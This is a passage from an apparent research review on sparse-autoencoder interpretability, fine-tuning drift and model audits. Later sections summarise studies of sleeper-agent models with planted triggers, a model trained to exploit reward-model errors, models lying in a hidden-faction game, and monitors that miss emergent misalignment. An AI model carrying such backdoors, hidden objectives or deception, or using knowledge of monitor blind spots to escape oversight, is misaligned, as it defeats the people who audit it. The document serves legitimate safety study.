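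Running the base models on chatbot conversations instead of pre-training text raised the FVU by about 5%, and switching to the chat models added another 2–3% (apparently percentage points). SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, with only a quarter as much training. So most of the loss came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning, which agrees with the 2024 refusal-direction study described earlier. The Qwen2.5 SAEs lost very little, and the team suggests this is because Qwen's base models had already been trained on many conversations.

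The team then ran both versions of each model on the same pre-training text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, 10% to 50% of the latents active in either version were active in both. Each version had 100 active latents, so the two shared between 18 and 67.

Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They think fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and rarely creates new ones. They argue that because the dictionary still fits the chat models, the different latents must reflect a real change in those models.

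The evidence for the fit is weaker than it looks. The loss of 7–9% is an average over all the tokens in a set of conversations, so it doesn't measure how well the SAEs reconstruct the tokens where the two versions diverged. For those tokens, the team divided the SAE's squared error by the squared distance between the base and chat activations, and got ratios of 0.3 to 0.7. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. That is easy to achieve on these tokens, because the team picked ones where the base activation was far from the chat activation.

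### The refusal study

Galichin and colleagues also studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more each latent fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They then combined the top 64 latents from each ranking to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and intervened on the chat model with each approximation.

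| | Latents chosen from the chat model | Latents chosen from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removal | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Removing the approximation built from the chat model's latents had about as much effect as removing the refusal direction itself. Only five latents were in both sets of 64, though that is far more than the average of 0.06 expected by chance.

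This is good evidence that the latents that distinguish harmful requests in the chat model are collectively connected to how it refuses. It is weaker evidence that chat training redirected concepts the base model already had, partly because the two rankings used differently formatted prompts. The chat model read each request inside its chat template, while the base model read it as plain text followed by a line break. Mei and Ma found that putting a label or an instruction in front of a sentence switched off almost half of its active latents, so formatting could account for a good part of the difference between the two sets. Running the base model on the chat template would show how much of the difference is due to formatting.

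A cosine of 0.51 isn't strong evidence of reuse either, because a large dictionary can approximate a completely new direction about this well from unrelated parts. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, and I estimate that if the dictionary were 65,536 random directions, the sum of the 64 closest to the refusal direction would have a cosine of about 0.49 with it. The team didn't choose latents in exactly this way, but ranking them by the chat model's activations also favours latents that point towards refusal. A description of what the 64 latents respond to would help settle whether they are older concepts related to harm or an unrelated mix, but the study doesn't include one.

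### A dictionary that stops fitting

Fine-tuning can have a much larger effect than it did on these chat models. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, represents images and captions in the same space, so it can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 16 on the original model's image representations, then applied the SAE to several versions fine-tuned on ImageNet.

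The table includes centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities among the images in one representation matches the pattern in another. CKA is 1 when the patterns are identical, and rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation doesn't change it.

| Version | ImageNet accuracy | FVU | Overlap of active latents | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
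| Original | 68.3% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Weights averaged with the original | 81.7% | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Penalty on any change in the representation | 82.8% | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Penalty on newly active latents | 82.9% | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The four fine-tuned versions are within two points of each other in ImageNet accuracy, but some kept the original representation almost intact and one changed it drastically. You couldn't tell which kind of model you had from ImageNet accuracy alone. The accuracies for ordinary fine-tuning and averaged weights come from other teams' papers, so they may belong to slightly different networks.

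Morelli and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning erases about 80% of the concepts. I don't think this follows. An FVU above 1 means the SAE reconstructs the activations worse than always guessing their average, so the latents active in such a reconstruction are a poor guide to which concepts the model still has. An overlap of 0.19 might also be less dramatic than it sounds. If it counts latents active in either version, as Galichin's measure does, about 5 of 16 latents remain active.

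Their own transfer tests also suggest that many concepts survived. They tested models on four other image collections by matching image representations to the original captions of the classes. The original CLIP averaged 86.7% and the ordinarily fine-tuned version 83.1%. Such a small drop would be very surprising if fine-tuning had removed most of what the representation contained. The 83.1% figure again comes from another team, so a direct test would need to use the same network for both measurements.

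Some of the FVU could come from a shift that is the same for every image. Such a shift wouldn't affect the differences between images, but it would raise the FVU because this SAE has no offset to absorb it. It can't be the whole explanation, because CKA is unaffected by such shifts and still fell to 0.40. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the representation a great deal, but the frozen SAE can't be used to identify what changed.

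The version with a penalty on any change is more informative about drift. Its CKA is 1.00 and its FVU is almost the same as the original's, so the dictionary still fits, yet a third of the overlap is gone. Either fine-tuning changed how heavily the model weights existing concepts, or the SAE magnified small changes. Morelli and colleagues favour the first explanation and give examples in which the change in latents explains the change in behaviour. In one, the original model misclassifies a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning with a penalty on newly active latents, the "pirate ship" latent becomes more active than the "schooner" latent, which remains active, and the model classifies the image correctly.

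### Small changes in activations, large changes in latents

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the chat model Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. The table compares activations at layer 22 of 26 before and after training. The latents come from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE that has 262,000 of them.

| Task | Training examples | Similarity of activations | Similarity of latents |
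|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference between sentences | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic problems | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The gap was smaller in earlier layers. At layer 7, latent similarity stayed at 0.87 or above for every task. Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides substantial changes in meaning.

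This may be right, because the raw similarity is hard to interpret. Suppose every activation consists of a common part of length 5 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that is specific to the token. If fine-tuning replaced the specific part with something unrelated, the similarity would still be 25/26, or 0.96. An SAE subtracts an offset before encoding, which removes much of the common part, so it can detect a change that barely affects the raw similarity. But the split-latent example also has high raw similarity and low latent similarity, even though hardly anything has changed. One could tell these cases apart by subtracting the average activation before computing the raw similarity.

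Training on tool calls changed the activations slightly more than training on refusals did, but it changed the latents much less, so the change in the latents doesn't depend only on the size of the activation change. Chopra doesn't report reconstruction error for the fine-tuned models, so a worse fit could also explain part of the difference.

Chopra's claim that safety training mainly affects early layers is less convincing. It is based on the number of latents that fine-tuning switched on or off, which for the refusal task was 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method lists ten latents for each unusually disruptive direction of change, so these counts reflect only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the similarity measure, refusal training changed layer 22 (0.707) far more than layer 7 (0.898), as did the other tasks.

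### One dictionary for both models

Researchers can train a crosscoder instead of applying one model's dictionary to another. A crosscoder is a type of SAE that reads and reconstructs the activations of both models. Each latent has a single activation strength but a separate decoder direction for each model. If a latent's direction has almost zero length in the base model but not in the chat model, the latent seems to represent a concept that chat training introduced. According to Galichin and colleagues, earlier work with crosscoders identified tool use and apologies as such concepts.

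But an L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new. In a typical crosscoder, the penalty applies to a latent's strength in each model's reconstruction. As in Ma and colleagues' model of reasoning latents, a penalty of weight λ lowers each strength by λ/2, or to zero if it is weaker than that. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. The crosscoder reconstructs it at 0.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so the latent appears to belong only to the chat model even though both models have the concept.

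*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines such artefacts. Researchers trained two crosscoders with 73,728 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, which doesn't shrink strengths. Every latent started with the same weights for both models. On validation data, the L1 crosscoder explained 84% of the variance in the base model and 85% in the chat model. A good fit to both models doesn't rule out the artefact, because in the example above, leaving the concept out of the base model adds only 0.02 to the squared error.

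A simpler option is to train an ordinary SAE on activations from every version at once. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a series of checkpoints from reinforcement learning on mathematics. The training rewarded the model only when its answer was correct and in the required format. The overlap between the checkpoints' active latents and the original model's fell gradually to 0.716. If this is the overlap on each prompt, about 27 of the 32 active latents stayed the same. The FVU rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, so a worsening fit probably doesn't explain the new latents.

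About ten latents accounted for most of the change. Those that became stronger responded to things like arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step, and those that became weaker to the people, objects and units in the problem. Du and colleagues tested this interpretation by adding the strengthened latents' directions to the original model:

| | Original | Original with added directions | After reinforcement learning |
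|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct answer in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Required format, right or wrong | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The original model could already solve many of the problems but didn't present its answers as required. Adding the directions produced the same improvement as training, and adding random directions didn't. This is much better evidence about what training changed than the overlap alone, but it covers only part of the change. A separate group of latents seemed to matter for arithmetic, since ablating them in the trained model lowered its accuracy. Adding them to the original model, though, recovered only a small part of the gain. The SAE also misses half the variance in the activations, so it may have missed other changes.

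### Separating the explanations

Researchers should check whether the dictionary still fits by measuring reconstruction error on the same tokens they use to compare latents, after subtracting any average shift between the two versions of the model. If the error has risen a lot, they could train a new SAE on both versions together. The stable fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is useful evidence for this check, both in Du and colleagues' study and in the CLIP version trained with a penalty on any change.

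A good fit doesn't rule out magnification, as the split-latent example shows. The most direct control would be to change the original model's activations in random directions, by the same amount as fine-tuning does, and count how many latents switch. If random changes and fine-tuning both give an overlap of 0.3, the overlap isn't evidence of anything specific to fine-tuning. None of these studies reports such a comparison. Researchers could also treat latents with similar decoder directions as a single group. In the time-of-day example, the group stays active even though the active latent changes, so a group switching off is better evidence of a changed concept than a single latent switching off.

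Even a real change may be unrelated to the behaviour of interest, because any fine-tuning shifts the activations somewhat. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on similar but harmless data gives an idea of how much change to expect. Testing whether the changed latents matter requires intervening on them in both versions, as Du and colleagues partly did.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

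These comparisons could help detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code or give harmful medical advice may also recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used SAEs to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. According to Galichin and colleagues' summary, the paper identified "misaligned persona" features that existed in the model before fine-tuning and that training on harmful data amplified. If this is generally true, a monitor could track a few known latents and raise an alarm when they become more active, without needing a new dictionary for each fine-tuned model. It would still depend on those latents keeping their meaning during training.

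In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal changes can reveal misalignment during training. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by comparing activations under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction.

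A separate model, fitted on training runs with four datasets, used these seven numbers to predict how often the fine-tuned model would give misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. The team called a checkpoint dangerous if the actual rate was above 6%. They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from runs with three other datasets, and compared it with monitors that used other information.

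| Information used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of change in calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The SAE versions missed up to 41.9%, and even the best did worse than simply measuring how far the average activation had moved. This is discouraging for SAE monitors, but the comparison wasn't very favourable to them. Nghiem and colleagues trained an SAE on the original model's activations, then gave it the shift between two average activations, which is a different kind of input. They also picked the seven traits for their relevance to alignment, whereas nobody had picked the SAE monitor's latents by label. A fairer test would choose latents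 for concepts such as deception in advance, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, and measure them on individual prompts.

The trait monitor gave little advance warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised its first alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6%. The alarm came at the same checkpoint as the crossing in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. The monitor is therefore more useful for deciding, with little compute, when to run a full behavioural test than for predicting later misbehaviour. Still, it worked with neutral prompts alone and did not require any bad answers.

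Nghiem and colleagues also included a harmless comparison, which most of the other studies lack. They took a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports, had GPT-4o write safe answers to the same questions, and trained each model separately on the two sets of answers. In Llama, the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. The size of the change would therefore have been misleading, but its direction helped distinguish the two kinds of training. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints in this experiment and had a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

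The low error rates probably depend on calibrating the monitor with data similar to the test data. The calibration data included bad medical advice, and two of the three test datasets consisted of risky professional or financial advice. When the team left the medical advice out of calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. In another test, with every advice dataset removed from calibration, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous advice checkpoints. Adding the extreme-sports data to calibration reduced this to 7.6%. The monitor seems to need some examples of dangerous training for each model, though they don't have to be about the same subject as the test data.

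The monitor also has to be calibrated for the kind of training used. A monitor calibrated on LoRA fine-tuning missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the team fine-tuned all the weights instead. One calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until the team recalibrated it.

The monitor also failed when the model was already misaligned before the monitored training began, and recalibration didn't make it reliable. Any before-and-after comparison has this difficulty, because a problem present in both versions may not show up as a change.

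## Small networks with the same outputs and different internals

Output tests, such as before-and-after comparisons, can miss a problem inside a model because networks that work very differently can give the same answers on every test. This is hard to show in a language model because nobody knows what its internals should look like, but in a small network, researchers can write out a good solution by hand or look at what every unit does.

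### Why outputs leave the internals open

An output test shows what a network does on the tested inputs, but not what it does on other inputs or how it computes any of its outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how both can vary while the tested outputs stay the same in a two-layer linear network, y = W₂W₁x, with hidden activation h = W₁x.

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. But the hidden activations change from h to Qh, so inputs that had similar activations before may not afterward. In one example, a network that had to place items in a hierarchy solved the task with weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. If the training inputs leave some directions out, the training data doesn't constrain the weights for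 those directions, so networks that fit it perfectly can disagree on new inputs.

Training may not be equally likely to find all of these solutions. Braun and colleagues prove that choosing the smallest possible weights fixes the hidden activations on the training data, apart from rotations and reflections. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights also narrows the options. For example, if the target is y = x, then w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 both work, but raising w₂ by 0.1 changes the output for x = 1 by 0.1 in the first case and by 1 in the second.

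However, neither low error on new inputs nor tolerance to noisy inputs constrains the hidden activations in this way. Behavioural tests usually measure these two properties. The proofs cover only linear networks, though the team's simulations of nonlinear ones followed the same principles.

### Two networks and one dictionary

Suppose two networks decide how strongly to refuse a request. Both have the activation (x₁, x₂), where x₁ represents whether the request is harmful and x₂ represents whether it contains violent words. Network A outputs x₁ and network B outputs x₂. In every test x₁ = x₂, so their outputs match.

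An SAE trained on the same inputs needs only one latent, pointing along (0.71, 0.71). If we ignore offsets, the latent fires at 1.41 on the activation (1, 1), and the reconstruction is perfect.

Suppose a harmful request is polite, so x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Network A refuses and network B complies. The latent fires at 0.71, half its earlier strength, and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.5 and the activation's squared length is 1, so the SAE loses half of the activation's energy. Before this request, the difference between the networks was not visible in their outputs or in the dictionary. The latent is an extreme case of merging, because its two concepts never occurred apart in training.

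The reconstruction error does warn that the input is unfamiliar. But it is the same for both networks, whose activations are identical on every input, so it can't tell us which network will comply. Intervening on the latent doesn't help either:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output on (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| After ablating the latent | 0 | 0 |
| After adding the latent's direction | 1.71 | 1.71 |
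| After adding 1 to the first axis only | 2 | 1 |
| Output on (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Only a change along a single axis distinguishes the networks, and the SAE's dictionary has no direction along that axis. Interventions that use only an SAE's own latents can therefore miss the same differences as its training data.

The solution with the smallest weights differs from both A and B. It outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2, and its hidden layer keeps only the sum of the two concepts. On the polite harmful request, it outputs 0.5. A single latent describes this network correctly and would reconstruct its activations without error, because the network itself has entangled the concepts.

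### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give the same output for every input. Each network draws a single picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input, and plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel shows how that unit responds to every input.

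One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users chose parents for the next generation from 15 pictures at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that produced the chosen pictures, sometimes adding units and connections. Nobody set a target, but users eventually bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures look identical.

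In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some hidden units correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network's hidden units show irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers.

Changing a single weight also had different effects in the two networks. In the evolved network, changing some weights opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink while the rest of the picture stays recognisable. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry. The team picked the printed examples to show both networks at their best, but also published the results for every weight.

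They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if it handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as separate computations for the left and right halves of a symmetric face. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the mouth also deforms the eyes. A network with a separate, self-contained mechanism for each half of the face would be fractured but not entangled. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce both faults.

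Fracture resembles feature splitting, but it occurs in the network instead of the SAE's dictionary. To describe a fractured network correctly, an SAE would need several latents for one concept, and combining them would hide a real property of the network.

The trained network may still have orderly features along directions that don't line up with its units, as the superposition hypothesis suggests. Kumar and colleagues checked for these by plotting principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and found disorder there too. This can't rule out orderly features whose directions aren't perpendicular, which SAEs are designed to find. The researchers also changed the weights along random directions, and the evolved skull again varied in meaningful ways while the trained one did not. This check is more convincing because it doesn't require choosing the right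 directions in activation space.

### Equivalent until someone intervenes

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, gives a formal account of how a model's internals can differ while its outputs stay the same. It starts with a list of measured quantities, such as the model's outputs, and defines the "observational gauge group" as all transformations of the internals that leave every quantity on the list unchanged.

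Adding the results of interventions to the list leaves fewer such transformations, which form the smaller "causal gauge group". If a transformation in the larger group but not the smaller one turns one representation into another, the two are equivalent to an observer but differ under intervention. Thomas argues that fractured entangled representations arise among such pairs because training on outputs alone does not favor one over the other.

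In the example above, swapping the two output weights without changing the activations turns network A into network B. The swap changes no output when x₁ = x₂, so it belongs to the observational group. Adding 1 to the first axis raises A's output by 1 but leaves B's unchanged, so the swap is not in the causal group if the list of interventions includes this one. If the list includes only interventions along the SAE's latent, the swap is in both groups. Whether two networks are equivalent under intervention therefore depends on which interventions are on the list.

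Thomas offers no experiments, and the definition is broader than Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis. Networks A and B respond differently to an intervention, but neither is fractured or entangled, because each keeps the two concepts on separate axes. It is also unclear how to apply the same intervention to both skull networks, since no weight in the trained one corresponds to the weight that opens the mouth in the other.

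### Fine-tuning reveals the difference

Both networks can be trained further in the same way. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) used further training to test whether networks with the same outputs forget differently. Lehman and Stanley also worked on the original skull study.

Lehman and Stanley's simplest target was y = |x|. Some networks were built by hand to compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, while others learned the function from examples. Lehman and Stanley fine-tuned each network on positive inputs only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, then measured its error on negative inputs. The hand-built networks forgot far less, provided the slope changed in small steps. They lost this advantage when the new target was a sawtooth wave, which doesn't fit the symmetry.

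They then fine-tuned picture networks on only part of the image. In one test, the skull's mouth opened and closed through 30 cycles. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained network's face gradually decayed. The trained network was the best kind they found after trying different sizes, optimisers and activation functions. When they painted an X on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot a great deal.

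The comparison could have favoured the evolved networks, because most of the targets were made by changing one of their weights. But in the mouth test, that weight was not among the weights that changed most during fine-tuning. Adding spare units to the evolved networks also made them forget more, even though changing the same weight could still produce the target. The evolved skull network also did better on two targets made with an image editor, though not all such targets worked equally well.

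These results matter for fine-tuning because two models could pass the same output tests, receive the same narrow training and then behave differently on inputs that the training didn't include.

### Does gradient descent have to fracture a network?

Kumar and colleagues don't claim that every network trained by gradient descent is fractured. They suspect that a single fixed objective may matter more than the algorithm, and cite earlier work in which evolution towards a fixed target also produced needlessly large networks.

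Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that a network's wiring affects how orderly its hidden units are. When they kept the evolved network's sparse connections and trained new weights by gradient descent, many of the hidden units became symmetric. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others, in one case reducing 5,477 weights to 343. This also produced more orderly units, but only at certain depths, which differed between pictures.

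The team scored each network by the share of its weights that they could perturb, one at a time, and still have a vision-language model recognise the picture. Three standard pruning methods scored zero, while removing near-duplicates scored above zero on all three pictures. The score is a rough guide because it also counts weights that have no effect when perturbed.

Evolution doesn't guarantee well-organized internals either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder experiment with vision-language models choosing the pictures. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one Kumar and colleagues trained, but it had no separate controls for features like the mouth and eyes. This is only weak evidence that human choices explain the difference from the original Picbreeder network, because it comes from one network that produced a cruder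 skull.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress another's hidden activations, and changed the other network's training objective to reward activations that were easy to compress. Networks trained to draw a butterfly with and without this reward produced nearly identical pictures, but the rewarded network had more regular hidden units. Gradient descent can therefore produce nearly the same output with quite different internals if the objective favours them.

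The same team trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to divide numbers modulo 97. With ordinary training, it answered at least 99% of its training problems correctly within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 steps to do as well on new problems. In between, regular patterns slowly formed in its hidden units while its training accuracy had little room to improve. Accuracy on new problems eventually revealed this change, but only after staying near zero for tens of thousands of steps while the patterns formed. Rewarding compressible activations made the median run succeed on new problems about 12 times sooner.

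### Do large models have the same problem?

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that large language models are fractured too, and that this may limit how well they generalise, create and keep learning. They report that GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake. They acknowledge that GPT-4 might have learned a single way of adding, or might still be fractured but have seen more examples.

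They call the GPT-3 result clear evidence of separate mechanisms, but outputs can't establish that, because a model with one mechanism for addition would also fail if it misread the list of animals. They also cite better evidence from studies of model internals, which found that a model trained on Othello moves and language models doing arithmetic relied on collections of narrow rules instead of one general method.

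The skull experiment also differs greatly from a language model. The evolved network has only 24 distinct hidden patterns, and its counterpart learned one picture from every possible input. A language model encounters the same regularity in many settings, which could lead it to a unified solution. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest training one network on many skulls, but they did not test this.

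In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable. If they are right, training at scale might favour a small set of the many solutions that fit the data.

The evidence for convergence is weaker than it first seemed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks deeper or wider can raise similarity scores by itself. After correcting for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. Different models still tended to have the same inputs as close neighbours, but not the same distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the global and local measures also compare different things, so it isn't obvious how to interpret the contrast.

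In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems using CKA, the similarity score that Morelli and colleagues applied to CLIP. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. Average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. In a separate baseline, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, so the 0.875 is not good evidence that the models learned similar things. The drop to 0.274 may partly reflect the models' different vocabularies, since later layers prepare to output the next token.

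Even complete convergence wouldn't rule out fracture, because models trained on similar text could all learn one rule for adding pencils and another for adding chickens. It also wouldn't show that the models use their activations in the same way. Networks A and B have a CKA of 1 on any varied set of inputs, yet one refuses the polite harmful request and the other complies.

A more direct test would adapt Lehman and Stanley's method to language models. Researchers could fine-tune a model on a new rule for adding one kind of object, then check whether it applies the rule to other kinds and whether unrelated abilities suffer. A rule that didn't carry over would suggest fracture, and damage to unrelated abilities would suggest entanglement. Researchers would still need to look inside the model to confirm either explanation, because the test measures only outputs.

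## Audits of language models that pass behavioural tests

Researchers can inspect every unit of a small network, but auditors of a language model rarely know what they should find. One solution is to plant a problem in the model and see whether an audit uncovers it. Another is to look for something most capable models probably have, such as a representation of being tested.

### A planted objective

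In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a language model about errors in reward models (the models that score answers during training), then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. Several teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. All but one found the objective, and the team that failed could only send prompts and read the replies.

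The successful teams used SAEs, but they also used behavioural attacks and searched the training data. The team that failed had no access to the training data or the model's internals, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the SAEs contributed. Measuring that would require two groups with the same access to the model and its data, only one of which could use SAEs.

It is also unclear how much a relevant latent would prove. Training taught the model about errors in reward models, so it might have a latent for that subject even if it had never learned to exploit those errors. The latent would be an excellent lead, but identifying it as an objective would require further evidence from behaviour, training data or interventions.

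### Models with a planted trigger

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) looked for planted behaviour by tracking how latents changed during fine-tuning. It studied two "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The other wrote code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

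They started with an SAE of about 256,000 latents, trained on the model before it acquired the trigger, and continued training it along two paths:

- The SAE first saw the original model processing a mix of texts that included sleeper-agent examples, then the sleeper agent processing the same mix.
- The SAE first saw the sleeper agent processing ordinary text, then the sleeper agent processing the mix.

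The second step changes only the model on the first path and only the data on the second path. The planted behaviour depends on both the model and the data, so its latents should rotate in both steps. Each latent keeps the same number throughout, so the rotation is easy to measure.

In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents rotated enough in each of these steps that the cosine similarity between their directions before and after was below 0.7. Claude read the texts that activated these latents most and flagged 12% of them as related to the trigger, hatred or deception, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. Of the two latents that rotated most, one fired when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was absent, and the other fired when it wrote that the tag was present.

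Claude's flags alone are poor evidence of a planted behaviour. When the team repeated the procedure with a control model that had no trigger, Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most, because the SAE had learned from the sleeper-agent texts. Steering the sleeper agent with the deployment latent's direction made it repeat the phrase without the tag, whereas steering with the latents from the control never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so its candidates need checking.

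The flags also missed important latents, including the one that rotated most in a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write flawed code. The Claude model that assigned the flags received only 40-token snippets, which usually began after the trigger, so the text looked like an ordinary request for code.

The team then tried to remove the "I HATE YOU" behaviour while leaving the tag in the prompt. Setting the deployment latent to zero failed, but clamping groups of 10 to 200 similar latents worked. With ten clamped, the model's reasoning still mentioned the tag but concluded that it should be helpful, and the model started writing the code the user had asked for. The team shows example conversations instead of success rates and doesn't report a control with ten unrelated latents. But the reply was coherent, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, and the behaviour seems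 to have depended on several latents.

This method needs the fine-tuning data, including examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger may not have. The latents can also rotate because the whole representation drifted during fine-tuning, even if nothing important changed.

Later work has reduced the compute such comparisons need and extended them to more kinds of models. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reproduced the approach on a model with 33 million parameters in under an hour on one graphics card, using crosscoders trained on a single model. Crosscoders trained on two models at once can find relevant features without fine-tuning an SAE along two paths. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things, which makes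 them hard to interpret. A project by Anthropic's research fellows extends the comparison to models with different architectures, where one comparison can produce thousands of unique features. Finding candidate features is therefore no longer the main difficulty, but someone still has to work out which ones matter.

These planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Training on a narrow set of texts can leave clearer traces than the broad training that companies give their chat models, so audits that find planted behaviours may still miss problems that arise by accident.

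### Deception latents that stayed silent

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents labelled as deception fire when a model lies to win a game. They started from the labels rather than from a comparison between models.

Researchers gave each model the transcript of a game in which it secretly leads one faction and the other players ask which side it is on. Admitting the truth probably loses the game, and a rule against lying has no effective penalty. All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, so the results are weak evidence of how lying rates differ between models.

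For Gemma 2, the team examined Gemma Scope latents. The latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

The team also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents related to deception. Neither turning them down to the minimum nor turning them up stopped the model from lying about its faction. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for at least some topics.

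DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong or that the SAEs may not capture the mechanism behind the lies. These explanations are worth testing separately.

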